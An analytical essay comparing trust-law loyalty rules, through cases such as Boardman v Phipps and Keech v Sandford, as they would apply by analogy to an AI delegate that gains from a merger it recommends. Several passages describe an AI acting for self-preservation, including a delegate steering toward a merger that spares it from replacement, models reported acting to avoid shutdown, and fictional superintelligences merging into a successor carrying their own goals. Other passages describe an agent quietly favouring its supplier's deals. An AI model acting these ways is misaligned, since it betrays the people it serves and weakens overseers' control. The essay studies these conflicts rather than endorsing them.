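# When an AI Delegate Gains from a Merger It Recommends: Sole-Interest and Best-Interest Rules of Loyalty

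## Merging AI delegates and the two rules of loyalty

An AI delegate is a software agent with standing authority to act for one person, its principal, across many matters, from paying bills to choosing an insurer or negotiating a lease. In theory, several delegates could merge into one joint agent that serves all their principals on agreed terms. Suppose Alice's delegate recommends such a merger. Its supplier plans to replace it with a newer system at the end of the year. The merger would keep it running as part of the joint agent and give it more computing power and access to many other people's records. The advice may still be good, since a joint agent that buys for a thousand households might get Alice cheaper insurance. But the delegate has a stake in the merger (whatever it or the company behind it would gain), and Alice relies on that same delegate to tell her what the merger would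 mean.

Trust law has dealt with a human version of this problem for about two centuries. When a person who manages property for someone else stands to gain from a transaction, the traditional sole-interest rule strikes the transaction down, however good it was. In *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, Langbein (2005) proposed replacing it with a best-interest rule, which lets the manager try to prove that the transaction was good.

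No personal delegate is known to have merged with another, and today's law places duties of loyalty on people and companies, not on software. Both rules therefore apply to Alice's delegate only by analogy.

### What merging could mean

The idea of merging comes from writing about AI systems with goals of their own. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to a futurist mailing list, began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing deals because each side knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of those costs but take on agency costs, the costs of keeping managers faithful to the owners. Dai argued that two AIs could merge without bearing agency costs indefinitely. They would build a third AI that optimises a weighted average of their goals, then give it all their information and assets.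 Each original would have to check the new AI only once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

For delegates, "merger" covers a range of arrangements. The loosest is a binding coalition, in which Alice's and Bob's delegates stay separate and each still answers to its own principal, but both commit to acting together on certain matters, such as buying insurance as a group. This is close to what Dai calls trade. It resembles a merger to the extent that neither delegate can leave when a joint decision goes against its principal. A shared decision procedure goes further. Dai imagined minds that cannot fuse but can modify themselves to adopt the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party checking that all of them have done so. Alice's delegate would keep running with her records and instructions, but it would choose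 by a formula that also counts Bob's interests. In the fullest merger, a single successor replaces both delegates, which shut down.

AI 2027, a fictional scenario about the arrival of superintelligent AI, describes how two distrustful parties might carry out that last kind of merger. They design the successor together and then replace the old systems in stages, each side monitoring the other. If one side defects when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the successor. A merger between Alice's and Bob's delegates would be less dramatic, but the same problem would arise. The parties can trust the arrangement because backing out gets harder at every stage, which is a drawback for a principal who changes her mind. Once a successor has absorbed her delegate, leaving may mean starting again with nothing, whereas she could leave a coalition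 at the next renewal date if the terms provide for one.

Alice may also have to give up her power to dismiss the delegate. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai pointed out that an AI that a human can shut down or alter seemingly could not merge with an AI that lacks this property or has it in a different form. If Alice can switch off her delegate and Bob cannot switch off his, they would have to agree on one arrangement before their delegates could merge. A joint agent that any one of a thousand principals could halt would be of little use to the others.

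AIs may not be able to merge in Dai's sense at all. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a 2023 post, objects that AI systems increasingly seem unlikely to have explicit utility functions (numerical statements of what they value) that anyone could average. The post adds that expecting AIs to read each other's source code is like expecting humans to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. The first objection applies to merging the AIs' own goals. It is weaker against a merger of delegates, which would combine their principals' interests, because people can write those interests into terms without finding a utility function inside any delegate. Checking that the joint agent follows the terms would still be as hard as the post suggests.

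A merger could also go wrong because of that difference between the AIs' goals and the principals' interests. In AI 2027, the American and Chinese superintelligences themselves propose a "consensus" successor, supposedly built to want both countries to flourish. It is actually a compromise between the two AIs, and it inherits their goals. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that this would happen, but it shows why a principal would want to know whose interests went into the formula as well as how it divides them.

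### A weighted sum for two principals

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, turned from AIs that merge their own goals to people who share one machine, whether two nations with a powerful AI system or a couple with a domestic robot. If such parties cannot agree on what the machine should do, Critch argued, they will fall back on separate machines that compete. The obvious formula for a shared machine is a weighted sum,

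w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are numbers for how good an outcome is for each principal, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi supports it. When the principals hold the same beliefs about what will happen, any policy that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change could help one principal without hurting another, maximises a sum of this kind with fixed weights.

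In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) give an example in which Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. The last two columns below show the weighted sum for two choices of weights.

| Division | Value to Alice | Value to Bob | Sum at 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum at 0.7 (Alice) and 0.3 (Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
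| All to Alice | 30 | 0 | 15 | 21 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 0 | 30 | 15 | 9 |

The robot cuts the cake in half when Alice and Bob have equal weights, but gives Alice all of it when her weight is 0.7 and Bob's is 0.3. It switches when Alice's weight passes two thirds, because 30 times her weight then exceeds 20. Changing her weight from 0.65 to 0.70 in the merger terms might look like rounding, but Bob would lose his half of the cake.

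The weights also mean little apart from the scale used to record each person's satisfaction. If Alice's delegate reported her values as 90 and 60 instead of 30 and 20, equal weights would give her the whole cake, by 45 to 40. In a merger of delegates, the reports would presumably come from the delegates themselves, which have a stake in getting the merger agreed.

Fixed weights fail in a different way when the principals disagree about the facts. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, although neither cares about the colour. Critch and Russell consider a robot that gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Based on their own beliefs, Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, so both prefer this policy to a guaranteed half, worth 20. No fixed pair of weights produces the policy. The colour changes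 none of the values in the table, so the weights would have to make "all to Alice" and "all to Bob" both best. But under any weights, at least one of those options scores 15 or less, while an even split scores 20.

Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent must shift the weights it gives its principals over time, towards the principal whose beliefs better predicted what the agent observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, seeing a red cake multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. The ratio becomes nine to one in Alice's favour, as if the robot had settled a bet between them.

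This is a material fact for someone deciding whether to join a merger. Bob could accept "equal weights", correctly judge the deal good by his own beliefs, and hold only a tenth of the priority after a single observation. The proof assumes that both principals know the policy and each other's beliefs when they adopt it. A principal who hears about the terms only from a delegate may not know the policy or the other principal's beliefs.

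### Who holds the stake

Saying that "the delegate" gains from a merger doesn't specify which entity gains. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, treat identifying the entity as a general problem for law. AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, and what looks like one agent is often a group of instances running on several models. In Alice's case, at least three entities could be the one that gains.

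One is the running delegate, the instance that has her instructions and remembers her affairs. If goals belong to it, replacement at the end of the year would end it, and a merger offers it a way to continue. But in a single-successor merger the original shuts down anyway, so its stake in continued operation depends on whether a joint agent with some of its memory and aims counts as the same agent. Arbel and colleagues compare this question to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one, and find that psychological continuity does not settle how much change an agent can survive.

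Another candidate is the model behind the delegate, the trained network on which a great many delegates may run at once. Arbel and colleagues observe that if all instances of a model share the same goals, the model has no reason to resist the end of one conversation, since other instances continue. On that view, Alice's delegate has little to lose by being replaced, while the model may gain a good deal if the merger moves a thousand households onto agents built on it. Arbel and colleagues draw the same lesson from Anthropic's commitment to preserve its models' weights (the numbers that training produces), which the company made partly because some models had acted to avoid shutdown. The commitment can reassure a system only if the weights are what has the goals.

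Researchers cannot yet determine an AI's goals by examining its internal workings. They have to infer them from its behaviour, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals. A rule of loyalty that required proof of what the delegate wanted would therefore be very hard to apply.

The company that supplies the delegate is a much easier case. It might earn more from a joint agent, or keep customers longer once their affairs are pooled. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe an ordinary version of this conflict, which they call the agentic loyalty problem. A user asks for an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because its company has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the lower price. The example doesn't depend on the software having wishes of its own, and a court could establish the company's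 gain by reading its contracts and accounts.

These stakes can conflict. Alice's supplier wants to retire the delegate, but the supplier would lose a customer if the joint agent ran on a rival's model. A delegate trained to favour its supplier would then advise against the merger, and that advice might be wrong.

### Fiduciaries, trustees and agents

A fiduciary is a person who has power over someone else's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Trustees are the strictest example. A settlor places property in a trust, and the trustee manages it for the beneficiary. In law, an agent agrees with a principal to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Riedl and Desai illustrate the agent's duty of loyalty with a buyer sent out to get 100 widgets for $10,000. A buyer who finds them for $9,000, bills the principal $10,000 and keeps the difference breaches that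 duty, even though the principal paid no more than planned.

Alice's delegate looks more like an agent than a trustee. Langbein explains that this difference matters because a principal can ordinarily change or end an agent's authority at will, so an agent who wants to go ahead with a conflicted transaction need only persuade the principal to authorise it. The trustee of an irrevocable trust usually has no such person to ask, because the settlor has died. A merger could make the delegate more like a trustee. Before the merger, it answers to Alice, who can dismiss it. Afterwards, at least in the single-successor form, it manages the affairs of many people, as a trustee might for a large class of beneficiaries, and none of them can change its instructions alone. The decision to merge may therefore be the last one over which Alice has an ordinary principal's control, which is a reason to look,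 by analogy, to the stricter law of trusts for guidance.

None of this makes the software a fiduciary today. Riedl and Desai note that, unlike a human agent, a software agent does not agree to act under the principal's control and does not face financial or criminal penalties for misconduct. Arbel and colleagues propose changing this with an "A-corp", a company run by AIs and owned by identifiable humans that could hold property, make contracts and be sued for its wrongs. Under existing law, any liability for the advice Alice received would fall on her supplier or on another person or company involved.

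### The two rules side by side

Under the sole-interest rule, a trustee must act only in the beneficiary's interest. The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute for American states, words the duty this way. Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Duty of loyalty* section, which follows the code, a beneficiary may have a transaction set aside if it is affected by a conflict between the trustee's duty and personal interests. Under the no-further-inquiry rule, once the beneficiary shows the conflict, the court does not ask whether the price was fair or whether the trust benefited. Langbein quotes an Ohio court that said in 1875 that such transactions are set aside "not because there is fraud, but because there may be fraud."

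The remedies are rescission, which returns the parties to where they stood before the transaction; disgorgement, which makes the trustee hand over the gain; and damages for resulting loss. Only the beneficiary may choose to undo the transaction, so a trustee who regrets a bargain cannot use the rule to escape it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Duty of loyalty* section expressly requires a trustee to hand over any profit from a transaction that the beneficiary has had set aside.

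The rule has exceptions. The trust's terms may authorise the transaction, a court may approve it in advance, or the beneficiary may consent. The West Virginia statute also lets a court appoint a special fiduciary to decide in the conflicted trustee's place. Consent does not bind a beneficiary who was unaware of the relevant rights, or of material facts that the trustee knew or should have known and had no good reason to think the beneficiary knew. If the trustee has an adverse interest, the transaction's terms must also be objectively fair and reasonable.

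Under Langbein's best-interest rule, the law would still presume a conflicted transaction disloyal, but the trustee could rebut the presumption by proving that the decision was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest. Langbein's reason is that some conflicts benefit the beneficiary. The test is objective: whether a prudent trustee in the same position would have thought, at the time of the decision, that the transaction would benefit the beneficiary. A sound decision that later turns out badly can therefore still pass.

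| | Sole-interest rule | Best-interest rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the beneficiary must show | A conflict between the trustee's duty and the trustee's own interest | The same |
| If the beneficiary fails | The loyalty presumption does not arise, though the trustee can still be liable for imprudence | The same |
| What the trustee can prove in answer | Authorisation in the trust's terms, advance approval, or valid consent; a good result is no defence | Any of these, or that the transaction was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest |
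| If the trustee fails | The beneficiary can have the transaction set aside, and can seek disgorgement or damages | The same |

The two rules give different results when a merger was good for Alice but neither she nor any impartial body validly approved it. Unlike most settlors, Alice is alive and available, so in practice her supplier would probably ask her to click "agree" and rely on that under either rule. The loyalty rules concern the fiduciary's act, while the doctrine of undue influence concerns the principal's consent and allows a court to set a transaction aside when one person's influence displaced another's free judgment.

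## Boardman v Phipps: agents who profited while enriching the trust

In *Boardman v Phipps*, Thomas Boardman, the solicitor to a family trust, and Tom Phipps, one of its beneficiaries, bought control of a company in which the trust held shares. The purchase made £47,000 for the trust and about £75,000 for the two men. Nobody accused them of dishonesty. Tom's brother John, another beneficiary, sued for his part of their profit, and in 1966 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled for him by three votes to two.

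John relied on what English lawyers call the profit rule, which is closely related to the sole-interest rule. A fiduciary who profits from the position must hand over the profit unless the principal gave fully informed consent to the fiduciary's keeping it. The rule does not undo the purchase, so the people who sold their shares to Boardman kept their money, and the dispute was only about who should have the gain.

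### How the trust's solicitor came to buy the company

The brothers' father, who died in 1944, created the trust in his will. It held 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in Lester & Harris, a textile company with factories in Coventry, Nuneaton and Australia. According to Lord Denning in the Court of Appeal's *Phipps v Boardman* (1965), the three trustees were the father's widow, who was 83 and had senile dementia; her daughter, Mrs Noble, who left business to Boardman and trusted his advice completely; and an accountant, Wilfred Fox. A group of directors led by a Mr Smith held half the company, which owned a good deal of property but earned little from it. In January 1956 Boardman estimated that the company's assets were worth about £10 a share.

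That December, Boardman and Tom Phipps attended the annual meeting on the trust's behalf and tried but failed to get Tom onto the board. Boardman told Fox that the only solution was to buy a controlling interest. Fox refused to involve the trust. He said in evidence, quoted in the House of Lords' *Phipps v Boardman* (1966), that he "would not consider the Trustees buying those shares under any circumstances."

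The terms of the trust did not allow the purchase either, and only a court could have widened them. Hicks, who studied the printed case papers for *Proprietary relief in Boardman v Phipps*, thinks a court would probably have refused. The trust had no money to invest, it would end when the widow died, and shares in a badly run company were a speculative purchase. So the two men decided to bid with their own money and at their own risk.

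They began early in 1957 by sending all the shareholders a circular offering £2 5s a share, and later raised the offer to £3. Boardman used his position as the trust's solicitor to obtain the shareholders' names and addresses, and the circular drew on what the two men had learned at the annual meeting. Holders of 2,925 shares accepted. For the next eighteen months Boardman negotiated with Smith over a plan to divide the company's assets between the two groups of shareholders. He told Smith that he was acting for the trust, and he obtained detailed trading accounts and information about the factories and the Australian property. When Smith's group decided to sell, the two men bought another 19,061 shares at £4 10s each. They and the trust then held all but 14 of the company's shares.

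### What each side gained

Boardman became chairman and sold the unprofitable parts of the business. The company paid its shareholders £3 a share in 1960, after selling the Australian business, and £2 17s 6d a share in 1961, after selling the Coventry factory. The two payments total £5.875 a share in decimal money, so the trust received £47,000 on its 8,000 shares.

Boardman and Tom Phipps paid about £94,500 for their 21,986 shares and received about £129,000 on them. That left them some £34,600 ahead in cash, and they still owned the shares, whose value presumably makes up most of the rest of the £75,000.

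After the second payment, Boardman offered to buy John's shares in the company. John, a farmer who had never taken much interest in the family businesses, then began to question what had happened, and he started proceedings in March 1962. The will gave him five-eighteenths of the estate, so he claimed the same share of the profit, which is about £20,800 on a profit of £75,000.

### Three judges against two

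John first had to show that the two men were fiduciaries. Neither was a trustee, and they had no contract to act as the trustees' agents. The trial judge, Mr Justice Wilberforce, held that they had made themselves agents by representing the trust's shareholding and collecting information on its behalf. A person can therefore come to owe fiduciary duties by acting for someone else, without a formal appointment.

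The judges in the House of Lords disagreed about whether the information belonged to the trust and whether Boardman's interests conflicted with his duty. The supposed conflict was that the trustees might have asked Boardman, their usual solicitor, whether to seek a court's permission to buy the shares themselves. He could hardly have given impartial advice while he was buying them. In the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), Lord Leggatt reviewed the five speeches, and the table is based on his account.

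| Judge | Was the information trust property? | Was there a conflict of interest? | Must the two men hand over their profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Cohen | Not in the strict sense | Yes, though his decision did not depend on it | Yes |
| Lord Hodson | It could be | Yes, though the possibility was remote | Yes |
| Lord Guest | Yes | He did not discuss it | Yes |
| Viscount Dilhorne | Some information can be, but not this | No | No |
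| Lord Upjohn | No | No | No |

The three judges in the majority agreed that the two men had used information and an opportunity that came to them while they were acting for the trust. Only the trustees' informed consent could have excused them, and the men had not obtained it.

The dissenters thought the supposed conflict fanciful. Lord Upjohn would have required "a real sensible possibility of conflict", as a reasonable person would judge it from the facts. Fox had ruled out a purchase by the trust, which had no money for one. Viscount Dilhorne pointed out that John had not alleged this conflict at the trial, so nobody had asked Fox about it. Lord Leggatt found their reasons on this point unanswerable and added that Boardman could have declined to advise. In his view, the purchase aligned Boardman's interests with the trust's, since both would gain if the company's assets fetched their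 full value.

Even so, Lord Leggatt thought the information alone could justify the result. That seems right. Fox's refusal shows that the trust would not have bought the shares, but Boardman saw the trading accounts only because Smith believed he was speaking for the trust.

### Consent that fell short

Fox knew about the bid and said he was "only too glad". Boardman also wrote to Mrs Noble that he and Tom were making the offer personally. She approved, but asked where the money would come from, adding "The trust fund, I presume". Boardman wrote back to correct her and heard nothing more. Nobody consulted the widow, who was still a trustee but could not have understood the proposal, and nobody told John at that stage.

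Boardman could not have defended himself by proving that the trustees would have agreed if he had explained everything properly. Lord Guest treated actual knowledge and assent as the only defence, and in 2025 the UK Supreme Court confirmed that a fiduciary cannot rely on consent that the principal would have given if asked.

### The lease that the child could not have

The strictness goes back to *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a Court of Chancery case. A trustee held a lease of the profits of a market for a child. Before the lease ran out, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child's benefit, and the landlord refused. A landlord could normally seize a tenant's goods for unpaid rent, but a lease of market profits left nothing to seize. The landlord would have had to rely on the tenant's promise to pay, and a child could not make a binding one. The trustee then took the new lease for himself.

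Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, ordered the trustee to assign the lease to the child and pay over the profits he had made since the renewal, even though the landlord had expressly refused to renew the lease for the child. Lord King made no finding of fraud, and he accepted that it might seem hard for the trustee to be "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he was concerned that if trustees could take the lease whenever a landlord refused to renew, "few trust estates would be renewed" for the beneficiary.

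Lord Leggatt explains that a trustee who will get the lease if the negotiations fail may arrange for them to fail, or may not try very hard. A court could seldom detect the lack of effort afterwards, so the rule removes the reward for it. The trustee in *Keech* may have argued the child's case as well as anyone could, but he lost the lease anyway, because an exception for trustees who had tried hard enough would require the court to determine how hard each had tried.

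The House of Lords extended this reasoning to company directors in *Regal (Hastings) Ltd v Gulliver* (1942). A cinema company wanted leases on two more cinemas. The landlord would grant them to a subsidiary only if the subsidiary had £5,000 of capital or the directors guaranteed the rent. The directors refused to give guarantees and thought the company could find only £2,000, so they put in some of the money themselves and later sold their shares at a profit. They had to hand over the profit, although the deal could not have gone ahead without their money. Lord Russell said that a fiduciary is liable "however honest and well-intentioned", whether the principal lost or gained. Under that reasoning, Boardman's honesty and the trust's £47,000 gain gave him little defence.

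### What the two men had to give up

The court treated the profit as John's because Boardman had made it through his role as agent for the trust. John had lost nothing, and disgorgement of this kind does not compensate for loss, so the court did not need to work out what John would have had if Boardman had behaved differently.

Law reports differ on what the trial judge, Wilberforce, ordered, but Hicks settled the question from the case papers. Wilberforce declared that the two men held five-eighteenths of their 21,986 shares, about 6,100, on trust for John. He also ordered an account of the profits and an inquiry into how much the two men should keep for their work and skill.

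John took money and never asked for the shares. By then they were worth roughly half what the two men had paid, and he would have had to reimburse the purchase price to get them. Boardman kept all his shares and remained chairman until he became a government minister.

The court reduced what the two men had to pay by granting them an allowance for their work and skill. Wilberforce thought it unfair for the beneficiaries to take the profit without paying for the skill and labour that had produced it, and he said the allowance should be liberal. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Denning agreed because the men had acted openly, adding that a dishonest agent might get nothing. Their honesty therefore affected how much they had to pay, although it was not a defence to the claim.

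How much they kept is uncertain. Boardman's son told Hicks the allowance may have been as much as 60% of the profit, but admitted his memory was hazy. If he was right, and the profit was £75,000, John would have received about £8,300.

### The rule in English courts today

English courts still apply the strict rule. In *Rukhadze*, the appellants asked the UK Supreme Court to depart from *Regal* and *Boardman*. Because of that request, the court sat with seven judges instead of the usual five. It refused to depart from the two cases on 19 March 2025.

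The facts were far less sympathetic than Boardman's. Three men had worked for a business that was helping the family of a dead Georgian billionaire to trace and defend his assets. While still in their posts, they planned to take the work for themselves and disparaged the head of the business to the family. They resigned in 2011, signed their own agreement with the family in 2012 and made a net profit of $179 million. The trial judge let them keep 25% for their work, skill and risk, so they had to pay $134 million plus interest.

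The men argued that they should hand over only the profits they would not have earned without the breach. They said the family would have hired them anyway if they had resigned earlier and behaved properly. The trial judge had also found that, without any breach, they would most likely have agreed with the business to take half the profits. Under the test they proposed, Boardman could have argued that Fox and Mrs Noble would have consented if given a full explanation.

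Lord Briggs, writing for four of the seven judges, rejected the test because it would weaken the deterrent. Under the current rule, a tempted fiduciary knows he will almost certainly lose the profit and can only hope for an allowance. Under the proposed test, he could take the profit and later try to show that he would have made it honestly. He would hold most of the evidence about what might have happened, and few principals would pay to sue on those terms. The men objected that the rule is harsh on honest fiduciaries who put in their own time and money. Lord Briggs thought the allowance dealt with that better, since a court can fit it to the facts.

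The judges in *Rukhadze* (2025) agreed on the result but disagreed about the rule. Lord Briggs thought a fiduciary has a duty to treat the profit as the principal's from the moment it arrives, even if the fiduciary did nothing else wrong. Lord Leggatt thought the wrong lies in using the principal's property, information or opportunity without consent, not in making a profit. Lord Burrows saw the order to pay over profits as a remedy for breach of duty. Lady Rose, according to the UK Supreme Court's summary of the case, thought any change should come from Parliament, which had put the similar rules for company directors into statute in 2006.

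The rule applies only if the profit results to a significant extent from something the fiduciary had because of the position. Lord Briggs gave the example of a car company director who bets on horses in his spare time and may keep his winnings. A racing stable director who bets on what he hears at work may not keep his winnings unless the company agrees.

### A gain with no visible cost

By analogy, a gain from a merger would fall on the racing-stable side of that line. Alice's delegate can offer the other delegates her custom and her records only because she gave it authority over her affairs. Any gain it makes from the merger therefore comes through its position, as Boardman's profit did. The choice between Lord Briggs's approach and Lord Leggatt's would make little difference, because the delegate would be using both its position and Alice's information.

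Alice would see no loss and might pay less for insurance, just as the trust received £47,000 that it would probably never have had otherwise. Langbein criticises the strict rule because of cases like these. But *Keech* suggests a harm that would not appear in her accounts. A delegate that expects to gain from a merger has less reason to look for a buying group that would get Alice the same discount while keeping the delegate answerable to her alone. If it never looks, she will not learn what such a group would have offered.

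The judges based the rule on human frailty, which software may not share. Experiments are needed to find out whether an AI system favours its own survival, but the company behind the delegate consists of people with ordinary financial motives. The company's extra revenue from the merger could be paid over much as Boardman's profit was, though a delegate's gain in capability could not simply be divided into shares.

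## Langbein's 2005 proposal and the replies to it

Langbein objected that *Boardman v Phipps* would probably deter other fiduciaries from transactions that benefit a trust. A solicitor who knows the case has good reason to leave a badly run company alone, and the trust then misses a gain like the £47,000 made in *Boardman*. In the March 2005 *Yale Law Journal*, Langbein proposed letting a fiduciary in Boardman's position defend the transaction on its merits. Melanie Leslie, a professor at Cardozo School of Law, replied the same year that the change would leave trust beneficiaries as a class worse off.

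### A presumption the trustee can rebut

Langbein's rule requires a trustee to "administer the trust in the best interest of the beneficiaries". A trustee who has not acted in the beneficiaries' sole interest must show that the transaction was "prudently undertaken in the best interest of the beneficiaries".

Langbein called his proposal "quite a modest fix", because its only change is to make the presumption of disloyalty rebuttable instead of conclusive. The trustee would bear the burden of proof and would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced. A trustee with a conflict would still have to disclose the material facts in advance, and a settlor who preferred the sole-interest rule could write it into the trust.

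Suppose a trustee buys a house from the trust for a fair price of $400,000, and two years later it is worth $500,000. Under the sole-interest rule, a beneficiary can undo the sale. Under Langbein's rule, the trustee could keep the house by proving, for example, that the trust needed cash for taxes, that she had advertised the house properly and that nobody had offered more. Proving only that the price was fair might not be enough, since a prudent trustee might not have sold the house at all.

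### Conflicts that do no harm

The sole-interest rule rests on a belief that people with a stake in a transaction cannot judge it fairly for someone else. George Bogert, author of a leading American treatise on trusts, thought such fairness "not possible". Langbein answered that people manage it every day. His dentist may tell him that he needs a $1,000 gold crown and then supply it at a profit. Forbidding dentists to treat the problems they diagnose would prevent some unnecessary crowns, but every patient would have to find and pay a second dentist. So the law allows the conflict and punishes abuses. Sears, for example, took a $27 million charge to settle claims after undercover investigators found evidence in 1992 that its car-repair centres were selling unneeded repairs.

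Trust law tolerates many conflicts too. A man may leave the income from his property to his widow and the rest to their children, and name one of the children as trustee. That child may later inherit any money withheld from the mother. Courts allow the arrangement but require the trustee to treat the beneficiaries impartially. Trustees' fees also come out of the beneficiaries' money. For that reason, English law traditionally made trustees serve without pay, but American law lets them charge a reasonable fee because few skilled people would otherwise do the work.

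Langbein accepted that some conflicts should be banned outright because the temptation is strong and the abuse is hard to detect, such as an athlete betting on the team's performance or a lawyer representing both sides of a contested lawsuit. His disagreement with the traditional rule is therefore about whether a trustee's conflicts are more like the athlete's or the dentist's.

His examples do not settle that. A patient can ask another dentist before paying, whereas a beneficiary usually did not choose the trustee and may be a child. The father who named his own child as trustee knew about the conflict and accepted it. A trustee's fee is visible, so a court can compare it with what others charge. A trustee's private purchase of trust property may have none of these safeguards.

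### Courts that could not find the facts

The strict rule took its final form in the English Court of Chancery in the early nineteenth century, when that court was very bad at establishing facts. Lawyers had to write out their questions before hearing a witness, who answered them once, outside the courtroom, and nobody could follow up an unexpected answer. Until 1813 the Lord Chancellor was the only judge, apart from a deputy with limited powers. In 1803 Lord Eldon, then Lord Chancellor, said that in most cases of purchases by fiduciaries "no Court is equal to the examination and ascertainment of the truth". Langbein named the result "Bleak House law", after the Dickens novel about a long-running Chancery suit.

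Courts today can make each side hand over its documents before trial, and lawyers can cross-examine the trustee in person. Trustees also now keep much better records, partly because judges resolve doubts against those with poor accounts. Under the older American rule, a trustee without a conflict ordinarily had to give information only when a beneficiary asked for it, but the Uniform Trust Code, published in 2000, requires trustees to keep beneficiaries reasonably informed even without a request. Langbein concluded that a conflicted trustee can no longer easily hide the truth. He also found the old argument illogical because it relies on the danger of concealment to justify ignoring the merits even when the trustee concealed nothing.

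Langbein conceded that routine business records will not reveal every irregularity, and that amateur trustees keep worse records. Leslie (2005), in *Trusting Trustees*, went further, arguing that trustees know far more than the people they deal with, and that beneficiaries monitor them poorly even when they receive regular reports.

She discussed *In re Anneke*, a 1949 Minnesota case. For more than twenty years, a trust company bought bonds at slightly below face value and sold them to a trust at face value, through a company with a different name that it essentially owned. It sent reports on the investments twice a year, but none of its communications made the ownership clear. The trust document allowed it to keep its bond department's usual commissions and profits. The Minnesota Supreme Court still held it liable for the trust's losses, because the document did not plainly permit it to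 sell its own securities to the trust.

*Anneke* shows the limits of Langbein's point about records. Cross-examination helps only after a beneficiary has become suspicious enough to sue, and a trustee can send regular reports for decades without prompting suspicion. Under the strict rule, too, the beneficiary has to find out that the trustee had a stake, but can then win without disputing the price of every bond.

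### Good transactions that the rule prevents

Baron (1998), in *Self-Dealing Trustees and the Exoneration Clause*, sets out the traditional defense of the strict rule, which is that it discourages fraud by removing the motive for it, and so protects people who are too young or infirm to manage their own property. Langbein replied that the rule also discourages trustees from doing things that would benefit the trust.

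Langbein imagined a trust that owns a Monet and must sell it to pay taxes. The trustee sends it to Sotheby's, where museums and collectors from around the world will bid. The trustee cannot safely bid, even though it could win only by outbidding everyone else. A beneficiary could later claim the profit or demand the painting back if it rose in value, and leave the trustee with the loss if it fell.

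Suppose one collector will pay up to $10 million and every other outside bidder drops out at $9 million. If the trustee cannot bid, the collector wins at just over $9 million. If the trustee could bid and were willing to pay $10.5 million, the trustee would win at just over $10 million. Keeping the trustee out would therefore cost the trust about $1 million.

Austin Scott, who wrote the other leading treatise, defended the ban by arguing that a trustee who wants to buy may discourage other bidders. Langbein thought this worry absurd for an auction at Sotheby's, but conceded that the danger is real in country land sales, where an executor who wants a farm has little reason to look for rival buyers. Langbein would let the executor prove that he had promoted the sale vigorously and then made the highest bid.

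*In re Kilmer's Will*, a 1946 New York case, concerned executors who had to sell an estate's commercial site to pay taxes. An investor named Cohen offered more than the appraised value, but one executor, Ely, thought the Woolworth company might pay more still. The other executors agreed to turn Cohen down only if Ely promised to buy the site himself at Cohen's price if neither Cohen nor Woolworth bought it. His promise guaranteed the estate that price at no charge. Woolworth did not bid, Cohen did not renew his offer, and Ely had to buy the site.

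Some years later, several beneficiaries asked the court to undo the sale, presumably because the site had become more valuable. The judge accepted that the price was fair and that all the executors had acted in good faith, but ruled against Ely. He feared that upholding the sale would give less honest executors a "blueprint". Langbein thought such a plot "wholly improbable" and called Baron's endorsement of the decision gullible.

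In the Illinois case *In re Will of Gleeson* (1955), Gleeson had leased her farmland to Colbrook for two years. She died fifteen days before the third planting season, leaving Colbrook as her executor and trustee. He leased the land to himself for another year and told two of the beneficiaries. He said that good tenants were hard to find at such short notice and that the trust had lost nothing. The court gave the trust his profits from the crop. Langbein took the decision to mean that a trustee in Colbrook's position should let the land lie idle.

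Leslie replied that Langbein had not shown that the rule significantly deters good transactions. An honest trustee can first ask a court or the beneficiaries for permission. She also faulted him for ignoring the danger that his own rule would deter too little. She argued the point at length in *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule* (William & Mary Law Review, 2005).

The examples partly support both of them. A trustee who wants to sell a Monet through Sotheby's has time to consult a judge, but one with fifteen days left before planting probably doesn't. Even so, the worry behind *Keech v Sandford* applies to Colbrook, since a trustee who wants to farm the land himself has less reason to look for another tenant. Nobody in this exchange counted how many good transactions trustees give up because of the rule, or how many bad ones it prevents.

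Having to hand over the profit may be a weak deterrent in any case. Langbein quoted the trust law scholar Lionel Smith's observation that a rational, selfish fiduciary knows he will not always be caught. Suppose a trustee can make $100,000 from a disloyal transaction, and beneficiaries discover one such transaction in four. If she has to repay the profit only when they discover it, she keeps an average of $75,000 per transaction. If she could also wrongly persuade a court that half of the discovered transactions were good for the trust, the average would rise to $87,500. The extra $12,500 is the kind of cost that Leslie thought Langbein had left out. Its size in practice depends on how well courts can spot a false defence.

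### The comparison with company directors

American company law once treated directors like trustees, and a company could cancel any contract with one of its own directors. Courts and legislatures gave up that rule during the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries, because directors are often also the company's suppliers, lenders or customers, and the company may benefit from dealing with them. A director with a conflict must now disclose it and leave the decision to the directors who have no stake, who must judge whether the deal is fair to the company. In some states, a director who skips these steps has to prove the deal was fair if someone sues. Langbein saw this as evidence that the law can regulate conflicts without banning them.

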